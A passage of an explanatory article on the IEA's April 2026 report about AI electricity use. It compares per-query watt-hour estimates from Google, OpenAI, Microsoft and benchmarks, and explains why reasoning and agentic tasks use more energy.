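# The electricity use of AI tasks in the IEA's April 2026 report, and what it means for data-centre demand

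## What does the IEA report say about the electricity AI tasks use?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation with 32 member countries. It gathers energy data, publishes projections of supply and demand, and advises governments on energy policy. On 16 April 2026 it published *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a special report in its World Energy Outlook series. The report covers eleven questions about artificial intelligence and energy, including where companies are building data centres, how the centres get power, and whether they raise electricity prices. The agency published its first special report on the subject, *Energy and AI*, in April 2025.

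The IEA says it published this report only a year after the previous one because the field is moving quickly. Multi-step "agentic" uses of AI had since become commonplace, and AI companies had begun to disclose how much energy their systems use per task. The new figures on energy per task appear mainly in the executive summary and in a chapter on how much efficiency can slow the growth of AI's electricity use. Reviewers of the draft included staff of Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Mistral AI, as well as Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, who co-leads the benchmark from which the IEA took most of its watt-hour figures.

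### The basic terms

A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A ten-watt LED bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household bill. A trillion make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit the IEA uses for global data-centre consumption. "Energy per task" here means the electricity needed to do one unit of AI work, which may be an answer, an image, a video clip or a whole job given to an agent.

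Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Training is the computation that creates a model, and inference is running the finished model to produce tokens for users. Both mostly happen on accelerators, which are chips designed for the parallel arithmetic AI needs. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another.

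A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate tokens before its answer. The IEA defines it by the purpose of that chain, which is to explore and evaluate several paths to a solution. In an agentic task, a model breaks a goal into steps, uses outside tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and works through the results without a person prompting each step. One user request can therefore trigger several calls to the model. Whether an agent runs on a reasoning model makes a large difference to the energy it uses.

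### The headline claims

In its executive summary, the IEA writes that software and hardware advances have cut energy use per AI task at least tenfold each year in recent years, a rate of improvement unprecedented in the history of energy. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' current consumption. The summary also describes a shift towards tasks that need far more energy.

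The IEA says a simple text query typically uses less electricity than a television would over the same period, but it gives neither the television's wattage nor the length of the period. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) gives a similar but more specific comparison. It reports that Google's figure for the median text prompt to Gemini, 0.24 Wh, is about what a television uses in just under nine seconds, which implies a television of roughly 100 watts. The IEA's comparison is therefore plausible if the period runs from typing the question to finishing the answer. If it covers only the seconds in which the model is writing, the result depends on the model and the television.

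In its chapter on efficiency, the IEA compares heavier AI tasks with short text queries, which can use fractions of a watt-hour on modern systems. A high-resolution image may take ten times more energy per request, and video can take hundreds to thousands of times more, depending on its length and resolution. Attaching long documents or large datasets to a prompt also increases the energy used, but the IEA does not say by how much.

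The report's wording on reasoning and agents varies. The executive summary groups video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks together and says that such tasks can use "hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query" than simple text generation. The chapter is worded more carefully. It says that reasoning models use "materially more" energy than brief text completions, and that agents can use orders of magnitude more tokens than a simple query. Readers who see only the summary could easily conclude that any answer from a reasoning model uses a thousand times as much energy as an ordinary one, which the agency's own numbers do not support.

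### The figures in watt-hours

Those numbers come from a single bar chart, which shows five values for text generation and agentic tasks. The table below lists the values, with two columns of ratios calculated from them.

| Task | Model behind the figure | GPU electricity per query (Wh) | Relative to the medium model | Relative to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, medium model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reasoning off | 0.05 | 1 | 0.16 |
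| Text, large mixture-of-experts model | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.31 | 6 | 1 |
| Agentic, without reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reasoning off | 1.14 | 23 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reasoning on | 7.6 | 152 | 25 |
| Agentic, with reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reasoning on | 50 | 1,000 | 161 |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, so it needs less computation than its size suggests. The Qwen model has 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network) and uses about 22 billion of them for each token. The DeepSeek model has 70 billion and uses them all. DeepSeek's reasoning can be turned on or off, which makes it a convenient test case, and four of the five bars are for this model in one of those two settings.

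One answer with reasoning uses nearly seven times as much electricity as a small agentic job without it. The chart's bars for the two are easy to confuse, since a reader might expect the agentic job to use more, but the underlying data show which is which. The public leaderboard of AI Energy Score, the benchmark from which the IEA drew its text and reasoning values, lists the DeepSeek model with reasoning on at 7,626.53 Wh per thousand queries, or 7.6 Wh each. Metz and Bass give the same model's consumption with reasoning off as 50 Wh per thousand, which is the chart's 0.05.

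AI Energy Score runs each model on a fixed set of 1,000 queries, using NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and averages the GPUs' electricity use over ten runs. It sends the queries one at a time, whereas a large commercial service handles many requests on the same chips at once and spreads the energy among them. The IEA acknowledges in its notes to the chart that the benchmark is meant for comparing models and that its values do not represent an optimised service. The models in the chart are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and do not include ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

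The bars count only the electricity used by GPUs, which the agency chose because it can be measured most reliably. They leave out the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Hannah Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, estimates that the full total could be up to twice as high, because GPUs may account for only 50–60% of the energy in a large data centre. Scaling up every bar by the same factor would not change the ratios between them.

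The two agentic values are weaker evidence than the others because the IEA calculated them from the DeepSeek figures instead of measuring an agent at work. The calculation assumes a moderate job of four to six sequential calls to the model, so it does not cover agents that make fewer or more. The IEA asks readers to treat both values as orders of magnitude.

Another reason for caution, which the IEA does not discuss, is that the smallest number in the table, the DeepSeek model's 0.05 Wh per text query, is far below the values for older models of about the same size on the same leaderboard. For plain text, AI Energy Score lists 1,649 Wh per thousand queries for Llama-2-70b, 1,720 for Meta-Llama-3-70B and 1,870 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. These are equivalent to 1.6 to 1.9 Wh per query, over thirty times the DeepSeek figure, although the DeepSeek model is itself a version of a 70-billion-parameter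 Llama. Shorter answers, newer software or different settings between rounds of testing might explain the gap. Measured against 1.7 Wh, the reasoning bar would be between four and five times a text query and the agentic bar with reasoning about thirty times. The 0.05 Wh may well be right for that model under those conditions, but the thousandfold ratio depends on it and should not be treated as a property of agents in general.

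### How far "thousands of times" reaches

Even against the smallest baseline, the chart's highest ratio is exactly 1,000, for an agent that makes several calls to a model with reasoning switched on. Reasoning alone uses about 150 times as much electricity as the medium model's text query and 25 times as much as the large model's. For an agent without reasoning, the figures are 23 times and under 4 times, respectively. Some of these comparisons support the IEA's "hundreds", but none supports the plural "thousands".

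Other reasoning models use much more or much less electricity than the one in the chart. In the AI Energy Score results, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking needed about 0.28 Wh per query on the reasoning test, slightly less than the IEA's figure for an ordinary text query to a large model. EXAONE-4.0-32B, from the Korean company LG, needed 19 Wh. The leaderboard lists five small models both with and without reasoning, and reasoning multiplied their electricity use by between 46 (Qwen3-0.6B) and about 700 (SmolLM3-3B).

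The average multiple is lower again. Metz and Bass report that in the December 2025 round of the benchmark, which covered 40 models, reasoning models used 30 times more energy on average than models that lacked reasoning or had it disabled. Estimates for commercial conditions suggest a smaller multiple still. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, by Microsoft researchers, estimates that the median query to a large, well-optimised model uses 0.31 Wh, and that long reasoning and agentic queries use more than ten times that. This is a lower bound that doesn't rule out multiples of a hundred or a thousand, but it is a different starting point from the IEA's summary.

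The upper end of the range therefore comes largely from video, for which the IEA gives no figure in watt-hours. Ritchie notes that it gives none for images either. Multiplying the IEA's ratios by its own values for a text query, 0.05 to 0.31 Wh, gives only very rough estimates. An image at ten times a text query would use 0.5 to 3 Wh. A video would use 5 to 31 Wh at a hundred times and 50 to 310 Wh at a thousand times. Both the ratios and the text values are rounded, the video's length and resolution are unknown, and a range that wide is not much use to a planner.

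The contrast has become sharper in later presentations. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of slides that the IEA's Natalie Kauf presented in June, plots text generation on a scale of tenths of a watt-hour and agentic tasks on a scale of tens of watt-hours. Only the agent with reasoning fits the second scale; an agent that uses 1.14 Wh would barely be visible on it. The slides reasonably illustrate how much the electricity use of two AI tasks can differ, but they leave out agents that use less electricity.

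### What sets the total

AI's total electricity use depends on more than the energy used per task. The IEA attributes total demand to three fast-moving and uncertain trends: improvements in efficiency, growing uptake, and changes in what models can do. Better efficiency reduces the energy needed for a given task, while growing uptake increases the number of tasks. New capabilities change which tasks people ask for, so they can shift use from the top rows of the table to the bottom ones.

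The evidence on uptake is indirect. Major model providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold over the past year, but the IEA knows of no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI. The faster growth in revenue could mean that each person is using AI more, but it could also reflect higher prices or more business customers.

The trends also affect each other, because cheaper and more capable tools attract more use. The IEA identifies this effect with the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. A person can read only so many chatbot answers in a day, which roughly limits simple text queries, but agents strengthen the effect because they can keep working when nobody is waiting for a reply. In its press release for the report, *Data centre electricity use surged in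 2025*, the agency names AI agents as an example of the energy-intensive uses that are growing. It expects data centres' consumption to double by 2030 even as the energy used per task falls, and Kauf attributes AI's share of that growth to "new modes" of use such as agents.

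## How much electricity does a short text query use?

An ordinary text question to a large commercial assistant used about 0.3 Wh in 2025, enough to run a ten-watt LED bulb for a little under two minutes. This figure is based on three numbers that the IEA quotes in a box in its report: 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini, 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query, and a median of 0.34 Wh that Microsoft researchers estimated for models with more than 200 billion parameters. The report's bar chart instead shows benchmark results for open-weight models.

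The IEA introduces the three figures as official disclosures by major AI companies, but only Google's is a documented measurement. OpenAI's comes from a blog post that does not explain the method. Microsoft's is a calculation for other companies' open-weight models, so it does not show how much electricity Microsoft's own assistant uses.

### Google's measurement and what it counts

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), who all work at Google, took power readings from the machines that served Gemini. They first listed every language model behind the product, including supporting models that classify prompts and rank answers, and matched each one to the machines running it. They then recorded how much power those machines drew and how long they spent working or waiting. For each model, they divided the energy used over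 a day or more by the number of prompts in that period to get the energy per prompt.

The result depends heavily on which parts of the system the figure includes. Google counts four: the accelerators, the ordinary processors and memory in the same server, idle machines kept ready for surges and failures, and building overhead such as cooling and power conversion. Operators express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. Google's fleet averages 1.09, so overhead adds 9%. The IEA gives 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large data centres and 1.5 to 1.7 for older or company-run ones. The equipment behind a median Gemini prompt uses about 0.22 Wh, so at a PUE of 1.6 the prompt would need about 0.35 Wh.

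Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure for May 2025, to show what a typical benchmark would have reported.

| Component | Narrow method (Wh) | Full method (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Working accelerators | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.04, not counted | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02, not counted | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.01, not counted | 0.02 |
| **Reported total** | **0.10** | **0.24** |

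The wider boundary explains only part of the gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh. The narrow method also uses data from the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, to imitate a benchmark on fully occupied machines. Counting every component at those sites would give 0.17 Wh, and averaging over the whole fleet raises that to 0.24 Wh.

Across the fleet, total energy use is 1.72 times that of the accelerators alone. This multiplier is better documented than the doubling Ritchie allows for as an upper limit. The two bars for text in the IEA's chart count only GPUs, and applying the multiplier would raise them from 0.05 and 0.31 Wh to roughly 0.09 and 0.53 Wh.

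Google's figure excludes electricity used by the public internet, the user's device and model training. Google does not give query lengths or say which models or chips served the median prompt, so outsiders cannot reproduce the result. However, it is the only one of the three figures based on meter readings from a working service.

### OpenAI's figure

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not explain what the number covers or how OpenAI obtained it, and Elsworth and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly compare it with other estimates. It is unclear whether "average" means the mean, or whether the number includes queries to reasoning models.

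Uncertainty about what ChatGPT's 0.34 Wh figure covers is enough on its own to change the comparison with Gemini. If it covers everything that Google counts, ChatGPT's figure is about 40% higher than Gemini's. If it covers only accelerators, applying Google's multiplier would bring ChatGPT's total to nearly 0.6 Wh.

### Microsoft's calculation

The 0.34 Wh that the IEA attributes to Microsoft comes from an early version of *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*. The version published in the journal *Joule* in 2026 gives 0.31 Wh. The difference is small compared with the spread among its simulated queries, the middle half of which use between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

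The method works out how much of a server's time one answer takes up. With the researchers' allowance for future efficiency gains left out, the formula is:

Energy per query (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ server throughput (tokens per second) ÷ 3.6

Throughput here means all the tokens the server produces each second for everyone using it. The 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours.

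The researchers assume that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, runs on a server with eight H100 GPUs that can draw up to 10.2 kW and typically draws 70% of that, or 7.14 kW. In one benchmark they use, this server produces 2,050 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer, around 240 words, takes up 0.146 seconds of server time. The server uses 1.04 kilojoules, or 0.29 Wh, in that time, and a PUE of 1.2 raises the total to 0.35 Wh.

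A second benchmark in the same paper, with the same model and the same prompt and answer lengths, gives a throughput of 3,662 tokens per second, which lowers the result to just under 0.2 Wh. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on the throughput figure, which can vary by nearly a factor of two for one model on one type of server.

To allow for such variation, the researchers fitted a curve to the benchmark results and ran the calculation 10,000 times with different answer lengths, power levels and PUEs. The headline median combines results from three models: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra. The researchers chose models above 200 billion parameters because they considered them a reasonable stand-in for commercial models such as GPT-4o, but outsiders cannot check that assumption.

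The calculation assumes a prompt of 500 tokens and leaves out the energy needed to read it. When the researchers included that energy, the median changed by less than 7%, but the change was much larger for prompts of 5,000 tokens. The 0.31 Wh figure therefore applies to short questions and would be too low for a question about a long attached document.

The estimate also covers slightly less than Google's. It includes the whole server and the building's overhead but leaves out idle machines. The researchers add 31% for uneven demand, spare servers and networking only when they estimate a whole service's total. Without idle machines, Google's figure would be about 0.22 Wh, so the two estimates are 0.22 and 0.31 Wh when they cover roughly the same things.

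The IEA's chart also shows 0.31 Wh for a query to a large model. The match with the Microsoft estimate is a coincidence, because the chart's value covers only GPUs and comes from a test that handles one query at a time.

### Why the median is a poor guide to totals

Google's figure for the median prompt is the average for one of the models behind Gemini, not a measurement of an individual prompt. Elsworth and colleagues rank the models by their average energy per prompt, count prompts up the list until they reach the halfway point, and use the average for the model they land on. They prefer this to a mean because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, either because those prompts involve many tokens or because they go to models whose machines are underused.

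The median is a sensible measure of what a typical question uses. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) adds that most queries are simple, so the median query is probably short and undemanding. The mean matters more to a company or a grid planner, because total electricity use is the number of queries multiplied by the mean, which includes the queries that use the most electricity.

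Suppose an assistant sends 60 of every 100 prompts to a light model that uses 0.2 Wh per prompt, 30 to a medium model that uses 0.5 Wh, and 10 to a heavy model that uses 5 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh and the mean is 0.77 Wh. The heavy model handles a tenth of the prompts but uses almost two-thirds of the electricity. If it used twice as much per prompt, the mean would rise to 1.27 Wh while the median stayed at 0.2 Wh.

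Google does not give a mean for Gemini, but the Microsoft paper gives enough data to calculate one for its own simulation. In that simulation, a billion ordinary chat queries use 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh each. Removing the 31% allowance for running a whole service leaves a mean of about 0.56 Wh, which is 1.8 times the paper's published median of 0.31 Wh. The researchers find that the total for a billion queries would more than double if one query in ten were long.

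Multiplying 0.24 or 0.31 Wh by the number of daily queries therefore gives too low a total. The IEA instead assumes a blended average of 1 Wh, to allow for reasoning and other heavier work. Altman's figure may already be a mean, which would make it the most useful of the three for estimating total use, but OpenAI would have to confirm this.

### How the estimates came down

The figure most people heard first, roughly 3 Wh per ChatGPT request, was about ten times higher. Alex de Vries published it in *Joule* in 2023, basing it on the specifications of NVIDIA's A100 chips, a model with 175 billion parameters, and assumptions about the length of a typical exchange.

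*How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (Epoch AI, 2025) repeated the calculation with newer assumptions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumed that GPT-4o uses about 100 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter needs two arithmetic operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 100 trillion operations. Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh per query, based on the power consumption of the H100 chips that would do this work. It called the 500-token assumption somewhat pessimistic, because responses in one dataset of chatbot conversations averaged 261 tokens.

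The estimate fell from 3 to 0.3 Wh partly because companies cut consumption by moving to smaller models and better chips, and partly because the 2023 figure was too high. According to the Microsoft researchers, that figure never described a production service because it ignored batching, the sharing of chips among many simultaneous requests.

Batching saves energy because a GPU has to read the model's parameters from its memory to produce each token, and one read can serve every user in the batch. With a hundred users, one pass through the parameters yields a hundred tokens for far less than a hundred times the energy of producing one. Batching also spreads the server's idle power over more users. According to the Microsoft paper, that idle power is 2.7 kW, about a quarter of the server's peak. In the formula, batching appears as higher throughput.

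The researchers make the same criticism of the IEA's first report on AI, from April 2025. They adjusted its estimates to assume that models run with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than 16-bit ones, and compared them with their own results. They did the same with a score from the AI Energy Score benchmark. The ratios in the last column are calculated from their figures.

| Earlier estimate | Adjusted value (Wh) | Microsoft's estimate (Wh) | Ratio |
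|---|---|---|---|
| IEA 2025, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 | 0.63 | 3.6 |
| De Vries 2023, average ChatGPT query | 2.9 | 0.31 | 9 |
| AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 | 0.09 | 11 |
| IEA 2025, Mixtral 8x22B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 21 |

These ratios fit the paper's claim that estimates from non-production settings are 4 to 20 times too high. Its authors all work for a company that sells AI services and would benefit from lower public estimates, so independent measurements matter. The paper lists two tests of Llama 3.1 70B under batched conditions, which come to 0.04 and 0.05 Wh after the same adjustment. A batched test of Mixtral 8x22B comes to 0.11 Wh, nearly twice Microsoft's estimate but less than a tenth of the IEA's. Most such tests count only GPUs, which explains some of the difference, but far less than a factor of ten. The criticism of the IEA's 2025 values therefore looks right, although the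 size of the error depends on the model.

### Does the 2026 chart have the same weakness?

It does, by design. AI Energy Score, the source of the chart's text values, rules out batching so that a score reflects the model and not the skill of whoever serves it. It also runs text models with 16-bit numbers. Taking the bars as typical consumption would repeat the 2025 mistake.

The smallest bar, 0.05 Wh for the DeepSeek model, is puzzling because it doesn't look too high. It is about what the batched tests found for a Llama model of the same size, but the benchmark's own older score for such a Llama was 1.72 Wh before Microsoft's adjustment.

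The two raw scores differ by a factor of 35, and lower numerical precision could account for a factor of about 1.7. Shorter answers alone could explain the gap only if the new test produced about nine tokens for every 300 in the old one. The benchmark's table of datasets gives the length of the text-generation prompts, about 369 tokens each, but not the length of the answers.

A change in the benchmark's rules is another possible explanation. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which describes a later edition of the benchmark, mentions consistent "batching strategies" but does not say that the batch size is still one. But a new rule for all models would not explain everything, because Apertus-70B-Instruct, a Swiss model released in September 2025, scored 0.70 Wh on the same leaderboard, 14 times the DeepSeek figure.

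The other scores on the AI Energy Score leaderboard suggest that the old value may be an outlier. Among smaller models, energy use rises roughly in proportion to size: 17 Wh per thousand queries for Meta-Llama-3-8B, 26 for Llama-2-13b and 56 for Yi-1.5-34B. Meta-Llama-3-70B has about twice as many parameters as the Yi model but uses 31 times the energy, at 1,720 Wh per thousand queries. If the trend among the smaller models continued, a 70-billion-parameter model would use about 0.12 Wh per query.

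The jump comes where models become too large for one GPU. Spreading a model over several chips can leave some of them idle but still drawing power, and according to the benchmark's instructions, testing smaller models on several GPUs may misrepresent their performance. The published data don't show whether this caused the jump. If it did, the old score was more than ten times too high for reasons that have little to do with the model, and the new one is within a factor of three of the trend.

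For an efficiently served model of that size, 0.05 Wh of GPU electricity is plausible. It is still a poor estimate for a ChatGPT or Gemini query, because those services probably use larger models.

### How well the estimates agree

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), an open database from October 2026, is the most systematic comparison so far. It contains 134 published estimates of AI energy use from 13 sources, covering tasks from text classification to coding agents. Each entry records the unit of work and whether the source counted accelerators, the rest of the server, idle machines, building overhead and hardware manufacturing.

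Bahi then converts the estimates to a common boundary of server plus building overhead. He multiplies estimates that count only accelerators by 1.72, the ratio from Google's measurement, and those that cover the server but not the building by a PUE of 1.13. Most entries need no change. As a check, Bahi applies the method to Google's narrow figure of 0.10 Wh and gets 0.17 Wh, not Google's broader figure of 0.24 Wh, because the narrow figure also reflects unusually efficient data centres, which a boundary correction does not adjust for.

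For a short chat answer, the 33 converted estimates range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of 100. Much of that spread comes from comparing an eight-billion-parameter open model with the 2023 estimate for ChatGPT. Bahi selects seven estimates for the main commercial assistants or large models in production and uses their median, 0.34 Wh, as the reference value, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh.

Five of the seven figures lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, a factor of 1.8. These come from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Epoch AI and other researchers who modelled GPT-4o's use from its response speed. Including the other two, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, widens the range to a factor of four, so the choice of assistant can matter more than one would expect from the first five.

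Those five estimates are also weaker evidence than five measurements would be, because only Google's is based on metering. Three others are calculations, two of them for GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. The fifth, Altman's, is the least documented. It is the same as the reference value of 0.34 Wh, but the estimates on either side are close enough that leaving it out would change little. The agreement among the five does make it unlikely that a typical short answer in 2025 used several watt-hours, or only a few hundredths of one.

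There seems to be very little newer company data. Bahi found per-query figures from only three companies, all published in 2025: Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Mistral's figures cover emissions and water, not electricity. Bahi's collection is selective and could have missed a disclosure, but Our World in Data was also still relying on the Google and OpenAI figures in July 2026. The latest measurement from a working service is therefore Google's for Gemini in May 2025. Google says Gemini's energy use per prompt had fallen 33-fold over the previous year.

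## Why does a reasoning answer use so much more?

A reasoning answer uses more electricity mainly because the model writes many more tokens, some of which the user may never see. On busy servers each token also uses more electricity, because long outputs take up memory that other requests could have used. The size of the increase depends on what is being compared. When researchers gave models the same questions with reasoning on and off, reasoning used about four times as much energy on average. Long reasoning answers use 13 to 25 times as much as ordinary chat replies. The IEA's chart implies a factor of about 150, largely because the ordinary answer it was based on was probably only ten tokens long.

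### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. A GPU can process hundreds of tokens in parallel, so a short question takes little time. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 300-token answer therefore takes about 300 passes through the network, and a 7,000-token answer takes about 7,000. For short prompts, nearly all the energy goes into decoding.

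Reasoning tokens go through the same process as any others. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested one model on two sets of mathematics problems, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning used more energy in this test because the model wrote more tokens, while GPU energy per token differed by less than 0.4% between the two modes. On AIME, a difficult American school competition, the model wrote 10,506 tokens per problem with reasoning and 5,991 without, and both tokens and energy per problem rose by about 75%. On MATH-500, an easier set, both rose by 21%.

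### Why long answers also cost more per token

The model has to use all the text so far to write each new token. To avoid reprocessing that text at every step, it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, in a key-value cache. The cache grows with every token and shares GPU memory with the model's parameters.

A larger cache raises the energy per token in two ways. The GPU has to read a longer record of the preceding text for each new token. If an answer doubles in length, total cache reading roughly quadruples, because there are twice as many steps and each reads about twice as much on average. The cache also limits batching, because the caches of all the requests in a batch must fit in memory together. Long answers leave room for fewer requests, so each request accounts for a larger share of the batch's energy.

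In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) found that energy use per token rose within single runs. They let four reasoning models write up to 128,000 tokens on fully loaded servers and compared the first 8,000 tokens of output with the last. The late tokens used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy each. By then, the number of requests running together had fallen to 19–37% of its initial level, while the GPUs still drew 78–94% of their initial power.

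### The Qwen 3 32B measurements

The clearest worked example comes from *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Michigan group behind the ML.ENERGY benchmark. They measured the energy use of 46 models on seven tasks, including image and video generation, across 1,858 configurations that varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. For language models, they used serving software that companies also use in production and recorded GPU energy once the server was running at a steady load.

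Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, can run with or without reasoning. The researchers ran it on one NVIDIA B200 GPU, giving it ordinary chat prompts with reasoning off and graduate-level science questions with reasoning on.

| Measure | Chat, reasoning off | Science questions, reasoning on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Average output (tokens) | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
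| Energy per token at a batch of 128 (joules) | 0.209 | 0.312 | 1.5 |
| Energy per token at the largest batch (joules) | 0.151 | 0.312 | 2.1 |
| Energy per answer (joules) | 95 | 2,192 | 23 |
| Energy per answer (Wh) | 0.026 | 0.61 | 23 |

The reasoning answer uses 23 times as much electricity because it is 11 times as long and each token takes about twice as much. When both tasks run at a batch size of 128, each token of the reasoning answer still takes about 1.4 times as much, so that part of the increase comes from the longer text itself. The smaller batch accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4.

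The B200 has 180 GB of memory, and 32 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 64 GB. That leaves at most 116 GB for everything else, or roughly 0.23 GB per request in a batch of 512 and 0.9 GB in a batch of 128.

The ratio of 23 depends on the chat service running 512 requests at once. Larger batches save energy but make each user wait longer for every token. A company that limited chat batches to 128 requests for faster replies would use 131 joules per chat answer, and the ratio would fall to 17.

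Across all the models Chung and colleagues tested, reasoning answers used on average 25 times as much energy as chat answers. Reasoning answers to the science questions averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh), while chat answers averaged 717 tokens and 184 joules (0.05 Wh). Individual models can be far from these averages. According to Michigan Engineering (2026), the energy use of open-weight models differs by a factor of up to 300 on some tasks.

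The extra energy per token depends on memory limiting how many requests the GPU can serve at once. That limit may not have applied in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, which found almost no increase. Its GPU used about 17.5 joules per token, over fifty times as much as Qwen 3 32B in the Michigan tests. A larger model could explain some of the difference, but the more likely explanation is that the GPU was serving very few requests at once.

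### Estimates for large commercial models

The Michigan averages include many models smaller than those behind the main commercial assistants, and they count only GPUs. For models above 200 billion parameters, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives a median of 3.91 Wh for a long query, with the middle half of its simulated queries between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. That median is 13 times the paper's figure for a short query, while the paper describes the outputs as 15 times longer (a median of 5,000 tokens against 300).

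The Microsoft researchers' estimate for long queries is probably too low. Their throughput data stopped at 4,000 output tokens, and they assumed that servers would maintain the same speed beyond that, though they acknowledge that real servers often slow down as the cache grows. Their estimate for the full DeepSeek-R1 model is 10.6 Wh, about half the 20.9 Wh they get by converting a measurement from the ML.ENERGY benchmark to the same hardware. But the answers in that measurement averaged 11,287 tokens, so much of the difference is probably due to length.

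Bahi's reference value for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, about 14 times his value for a short chat answer. The range is wide, from 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single study, which modelled commercial services from the outside, and the tenth appears to be Microsoft's. None of the ten is a meter reading. The agreement between 3.9 and 4.7 Wh is therefore weaker support than it seems. A few watt-hours is a reasonable figure for a long reasoning answer from a large model in 2025, but the evidence is much thinner than for short queries.

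### The same questions with reasoning on and off

The Michigan comparison turns reasoning on but also replaces everyday prompts with difficult science questions, which tend to need longer answers anyway. To measure what reasoning adds by itself, researchers have to keep the questions the same.

Yang and Armour tested 44 pairs of setups, each pair using the same model and hardware, with reasoning on in one and off in the other. Every pair answered the same seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, following instructions and using tools. With the servers fully loaded, reasoning multiplied GPU energy by 3.7 on average.

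This is far below 23 because a model with reasoning switched off still writes out its working when a problem is hard. In the AIME test described above, answers with reasoning off averaged almost 6,000 tokens. Output limits also held the figure down. Yang and Armour stopped each answer at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the test, and 17% of reasoning answers reached the limit, compared with 3% of the others. Raising the limit for four reasoning models increased their energy use by up to 6.1 times.

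*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) notes that when the answer is just "yes" or "no", the reasoning can be orders of magnitude longer than the answer. In its engineering tests, reasoning increased one Qwen model's total output 21-fold.

Reasoning multiplies energy use by more when the answer itself is short. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, and every token uses the same amount of energy. Reasoning then multiplies the energy by 201 for a 10-token answer, by just under 8 for a 300-token answer, and by 2 for a 2,000-token worked solution, although the reasoning itself uses the same amount of electricity in all three cases.

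Comparisons between different models vary just as widely. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared reasoning models with other models of similar size. The reasoning model used 14.3 times as much energy in the smallest pair, 3.7 times in the middle one and 1.7 times in the largest. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) found a factor of about ten for a very small Qwen model that reasons by default. These comparisons are less controlled because the models differ in other ways too.

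### Why the IEA's ratio is so high

The settings of AI Energy Score, the benchmark behind both figures, explain most of the 152-fold gap between the IEA's figures for the DeepSeek model with reasoning on and off. Files that Hugging Face published with the first round of tests, in February 2025, fixed the length of a text-generation answer at ten tokens, about the length of a short sentence.

The DeepSeek model's scores date from the December 2025 round, so the setting could have changed since the February round, but the scores suggest that it did not. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, Meta-Llama-3.1-8B used 17 Wh per thousand queries in February, and Apertus-8B, a model of the same size, used 22 Wh in December. Among models with 14 billion parameters, phi-4 used 29 Wh in February and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B used 27 Wh in December. If answers in the later round had been 300 tokens long, the scores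 would have been many times higher.

The table below tests the explanation on the DeepSeek model and five smaller ones. Its last column estimates how many tokens each model wrote with reasoning on, assuming the ordinary answer had ten tokens and every token used the same energy.

| Model | Reasoning off (Wh per 1,000 queries) | Reasoning on (Wh per 1,000 queries) | Ratio | Implied reasoning output (tokens) |
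|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.8 | 547 | 46 | 460 |
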